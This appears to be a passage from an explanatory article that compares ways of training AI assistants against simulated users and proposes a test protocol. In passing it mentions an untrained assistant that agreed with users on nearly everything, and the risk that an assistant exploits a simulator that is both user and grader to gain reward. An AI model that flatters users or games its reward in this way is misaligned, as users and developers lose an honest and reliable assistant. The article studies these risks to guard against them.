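- The simple role-player has a summary of what the user wants and instructions to act like a person, and it invents every message.
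- The second begins with a real user's opening message and invents the rest.
- The third also has a personality, such as an impatient user who answers questions with "just guess", or a careless typist.
- The fitted simulator learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with OpenAI's models.

To keep GRPO's comparisons fair, the researchers gave the simulated user the same personality in every conversation on a task.

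The table shows how each trained assistant did with two of the simulated users, on WildBench, and with real people. WildBench consists of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes only the last reply. Three judges that weren't used in training check that reply against a list of about 11 requirements. The judges' scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in training | Judges' score with the simple role-player | Judges' score with the fitted simulator | Requirements met on WildBench | People's win rate over the untrained assistant |
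|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 68.5 | 60.9 | 51.1% | – |
| Simple role-player | 88.5 | 72.9 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real openings | 87.6 | 78.2 | 56.6% | Not tested |
| Role-player with real openings and personalities | 87.6 | 80.3 | 57.7% | Not tested |
| Fitted simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

The four assistants looked equally good when tested with the simple role-player. With the fitted simulator as the user, the assistant trained against that simulator scored 9.6 points higher than the one trained against the simple role-player. It also came first with another simulated user, fitted to later conversations with different models, so its advantage was not just familiarity with the simulator it was trained against.

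Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants and paid each $10. Each participant wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list, after answering a few questions about it, such as who the readers would be. They messaged two anonymous assistants at once for at least five turns. At every turn they saw both replies side by side, picked one, explained why, and continued from that reply.

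People preferred the assistant trained against the simple role-player to the untrained one in 50.6 percent of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win (95 percent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so that training had no detectable benefit. The assistant trained against the fitted simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1 percent of comparisons (54.3 to 61.8) and the one trained against the role-player in 57.3 percent (53.4 to 61.1). Its lead tended to grow in later turns. Participants often found the replies of the assistant trained against the role-player thorough but stiff and full of bullet points.

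A 58 percent win rate is a modest gain, since people still favoured the untrained assistant in about two comparisons in five. The study also measured preferences between replies rather than the quality of finished documents. If one assistant asks a useful question and the participant picks it, both assistants can use the answer on the next turn, so the one that asked gets credit only if people like the question itself. The older practice of ranking single replies has the same weakness.

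Suh and colleagues replaced the model behind the best role-playing user with stronger ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the trained assistants did not improve significantly. Enlarging the fitted simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters did help. The resulting assistant beat the untrained one in 75.0 percent of the WildBench comparisons, up from 68.4 percent.

Suh and colleagues also used the same judges to train an assistant on single replies to real conversation histories, with no simulated user. On WildBench, it beat all three assistants trained against role-players, winning 57 to 63 percent of comparisons, and tied with the one trained against the fitted simulator. This assistant has an advantage on WildBench, which also tests single replies to real histories. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained against the fitted simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher than the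 one trained on single replies. Training on whole conversations can therefore do worse than training on single replies if the simulated user is poor, and in this experiment it did only slightly better with a good one.

### What this means for work with a checkable result

The choice of simulated user mattered most in open-ended work. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fitted simulator met more requirements than the one trained with the simple role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. The differences in mathematics and coding were not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend mainly on the assistant's ability to solve problems, while open-ended tasks depend on adapting to the user's goals over the conversation. This fits their finding that even the better training did not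 significantly change how often the assistant met requirements about correct code or accurate numbers.

A developer who trains with unit tests can reasonably conclude that the simulated user hardly matters when a request states everything, as a complete mathematics problem does. That conclusion doesn't follow when the request has a hidden goal. WildBench supplies the conversation history and asks for one last reply, so an assistant can't gain anything there by asking a good question earlier. The reward also contained no tests that could have improved the assistant's programming. In the experiment where GPT-4o's success rate fell by 17 points, the tasks were coding and mathematics, and the assistant had to get the requirements from the user.

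Gains in programming skill will probably carry over to real users, because the tests work the same way whoever the user is. Gains in asking questions, interpreting the answers and knowing when to stop are less certain to carry over. If the assistant asks which date format the export should use, a role-player with the specification gives the exact format, while the real shop owner might say "the normal one". An assistant that has learned only to ask the question will pass the tests in training but fail with the owner, because it hasn't learned to interpret a vague answer.

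### Writing documents with COLLABLLM

Wu and colleagues tested *COLLABLLM* with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person wrote one of the same three kinds of document with a single anonymous assistant, which was the untrained model, the same model instructed to ask questions, or the trained model. The conversation had to last at least eight turns. Participants rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the finished document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

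Wu and colleagues' headline result is that user satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent, but they don't name the comparison behind this figure. It may come from the ratings people gave their documents. Of those who used the trained assistant, 56.9 percent rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3 percent of those who used the untrained one. If that is the source, the gain is 17.6 percentage points in the share of top ratings. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, and with groups that small, the gap falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The shares who rated their document at least "good" were almost the same, at 91.4 percent with the trained assistant and 88.5 percent with the untrained one.

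People also spent 10.4 percent less time with the trained assistant than with the untrained one, and 15.6 percent less than with the one instructed to ask questions. Conversations averaged 28.4 minutes, so the first difference was roughly three minutes. Every conversation had to last at least eight turns, even if the person was happy with the third draft, so the study can't show whether the trained assistant finishes the job in fewer turns. The time difference may come from shorter replies.

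The comments give some idea of what changed. One person complained that the untrained assistant "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". The assistant told to ask questions sometimes repeated them. Users of the trained assistant liked questions that made them think of new things, though one had to repeat information.

Only the writers graded the documents, and there was no hidden goal to check them against. People who have just spent half an hour on a text may overrate it, just as the students who put more effort into their charts were more confident in them. The study also didn't record which choices the writers made themselves, how much they rewrote afterwards or what they remembered of the text. It therefore supports the claim that people enjoyed working with the trained assistant more, but doesn't show whether the documents were better.

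### Fixing bugs with an assistant trained to limit effort

The user study by Sun and colleagues is closer to work with a checkable result. They recruited 33 people with programming experience and used 100 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Participants worked with GPT-5, with the untrained 36-billion-parameter model, or with the same model after training on task success, user effort and preferences. Each assistant attempted each bug, which makes 300 sessions, or about nine per person. But the researchers write that they assigned each participant to one task and one assistant, so it isn't clear how they divided the sessions. Several sessions by one person are also weaker evidence than the same number by different people.

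| Measure | Untrained model | Trained model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-effort sessions, simulated users | 43.70% | 75.55% | 36.60% |
| Preferences followed, simulated users | 69.07% | 89.26% | 12.96% |
| Overall rating, real people | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Bugs resolved with real people | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The trained model did far better than GPT-5 on both user measures with simulated users, but real people gave the two almost the same overall rating. This may be partly because GPT-5 fixed more bugs, which people presumably valued. The simulated figures also come from an easier task, naming the functions that need changing. The trained model fixed only one more bug than the untrained one, so its higher rating probably comes from how it worked with people.

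The trained model asked questions in 98 percent of sessions, compared with 35 percent for the other two models. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79 percent of its sessions. It also asked more questions that took a lot of effort to answer than the other models did, although such questions had almost disappeared in training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort. A simulated user can look up an answer in the full bug report, while a person has to find and understand it. Participants also complained about generic questions, fixes that changed too much, and an assistant that repeated itself without making progress when they couldn't supply a detail.

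The interface showed participants the full bug report and the maintainer's correct fix. This helped them judge the result, but it put them in the same position as the simulated user, who also knows the hidden goal. A user who knows only the symptom, such as a wrong export, couldn't have answered the same questions. The study also can't show how much of the repair these participants would have understood without that information.

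### More realistic simulated users

Naous, Laban and colleagues trained their simulated user on about 344,000 real conversations. The model learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's, given a general description of the user's aim and the conversation so far. It also learned when people end a conversation. The simulator worked better when they started from a model without assistant training, because a trained assistant first has to unlearn its helpful style. Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator follows the same approach.

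Suh and colleagues point out that a simulator fitted to general chat for realism has trouble following long, detailed instructions, but coding exercises require an exact specification. The simulator can also become unrealistic as the assistant changes, because its training data doesn't show how people respond to the assistant's new kinds of replies. They suggest beginning each simulated conversation partway through a real one and continuing for only a few turns, though this leaves fewer turns in which a good question could improve the result. A designer could also combine methods by fixing in advance which facts the user may disclose, as *UserSWE* does, and using a fitted model to word the messages.

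A newer simulator also records how satisfied the user is. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a private assessment before each user message, with a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and a note on whether the assistant followed the instructions. This record could be useful because people rarely say what they think of the assistant. In the real conversations the paper used, only 14 percent of users' follow-up messages criticized the assistant, and about 1 percent praised it.

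Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred these ratings from the chat logs, with no ratings from the users themselves, so the simulator learned one model's guesses about people. The researchers checked the simulator against 909 conversations in mathematics tutoring and document writing that people had rated themselves. The 12-billion-parameter simulator had a rank correlation of 0.401 with people's ratings, which is still loose agreement but better than the 0.295 for a role-player of the same size.

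They then trained a small assistant with the simulator's private rating as the reward. It met 41.4 percent of the requirements on WildBench, up from 28.8 percent before training. Training with a role-player and a separate judge gave 39.8 percent, so the simulator's advantage over that method was small. Its main benefit was that it cut computation by more than half, because no separate judge had to run. Developers should still be cautious, because the same model plays the user and awards the marks, so an assistant can exploit its weaknesses in both roles at once. WildBench also can't replace a test with people.

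### A test protocol

The tests below go roughly from easiest to hardest to run. A developer who finds no gain in one test should fix that problem before starting the next.

1. Run the success check on new tasks. Compare the trained assistant with the untrained one on exercises that neither has seen, with the same limit on turns. Record how often the first attempt succeeds as well as the last, so that extra guesses don't pass for skill.
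2. Change the simulated user. Use at least one fitted to real messages, and compare the assistants with the same partner each time, since a difficult partner lowers everyone's score. Changing only the model behind a role-player is a weak test. The task score of Sun and colleagues' assistant stayed between 54.7 and 58.1 with five different models as the user, but each was a language model acting on instructions.
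3. Bring in real users, and randomly assign each to an assistant. Include an assistant trained on the success check alone, which none of the three user studies did. Let people stop when they are satisfied, and don't show them the solution.
4. Measure effort in the same sessions. Count replies and corrections, time the conversation, and include the time people spend repairing the work after it ends.
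5. Measure the share of decisions. After the session, ask people which choices they would have wanted to make, then work out the takeover rate from the log. The target depends on the job, since people hand over far more of some tasks than of others, as the study of about 250,000 Claude conversations found.
6. Test comprehension with questions about the finished artifact and a small change that people make without the assistant. Ask for any satisfaction ratings before the quiz, because a bad quiz result could change them.

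The third step needs more people than the published studies suggest. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 60 to 70 percent, a developer needs about 350 conversations with each assistant. At Wu and colleagues' rate of $10 per conversation, comparing two assistants would cost about $7,000 in fees. By comparison, one of Suh and colleagues' training runs used about 100,000 simulated conversations and 600 hours of graphics processor time. A developer needs fewer participants if each one tries both assistants on similar tasks, in random order.

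If the developer assigns the tasks, the success check can run on the result, but participants have little reason to care about the choices the assistant makes. If people bring their own work, they have real preferences, but nobody has written tests for that work. It makes sense to measure success on assigned tasks, and decisions and comprehension on a smaller group's own tasks.

A satisfaction rating can't replace the last step, even though it takes only seconds to collect, because the students in the game experiment preferred the agent that left them understanding less of their own programs.
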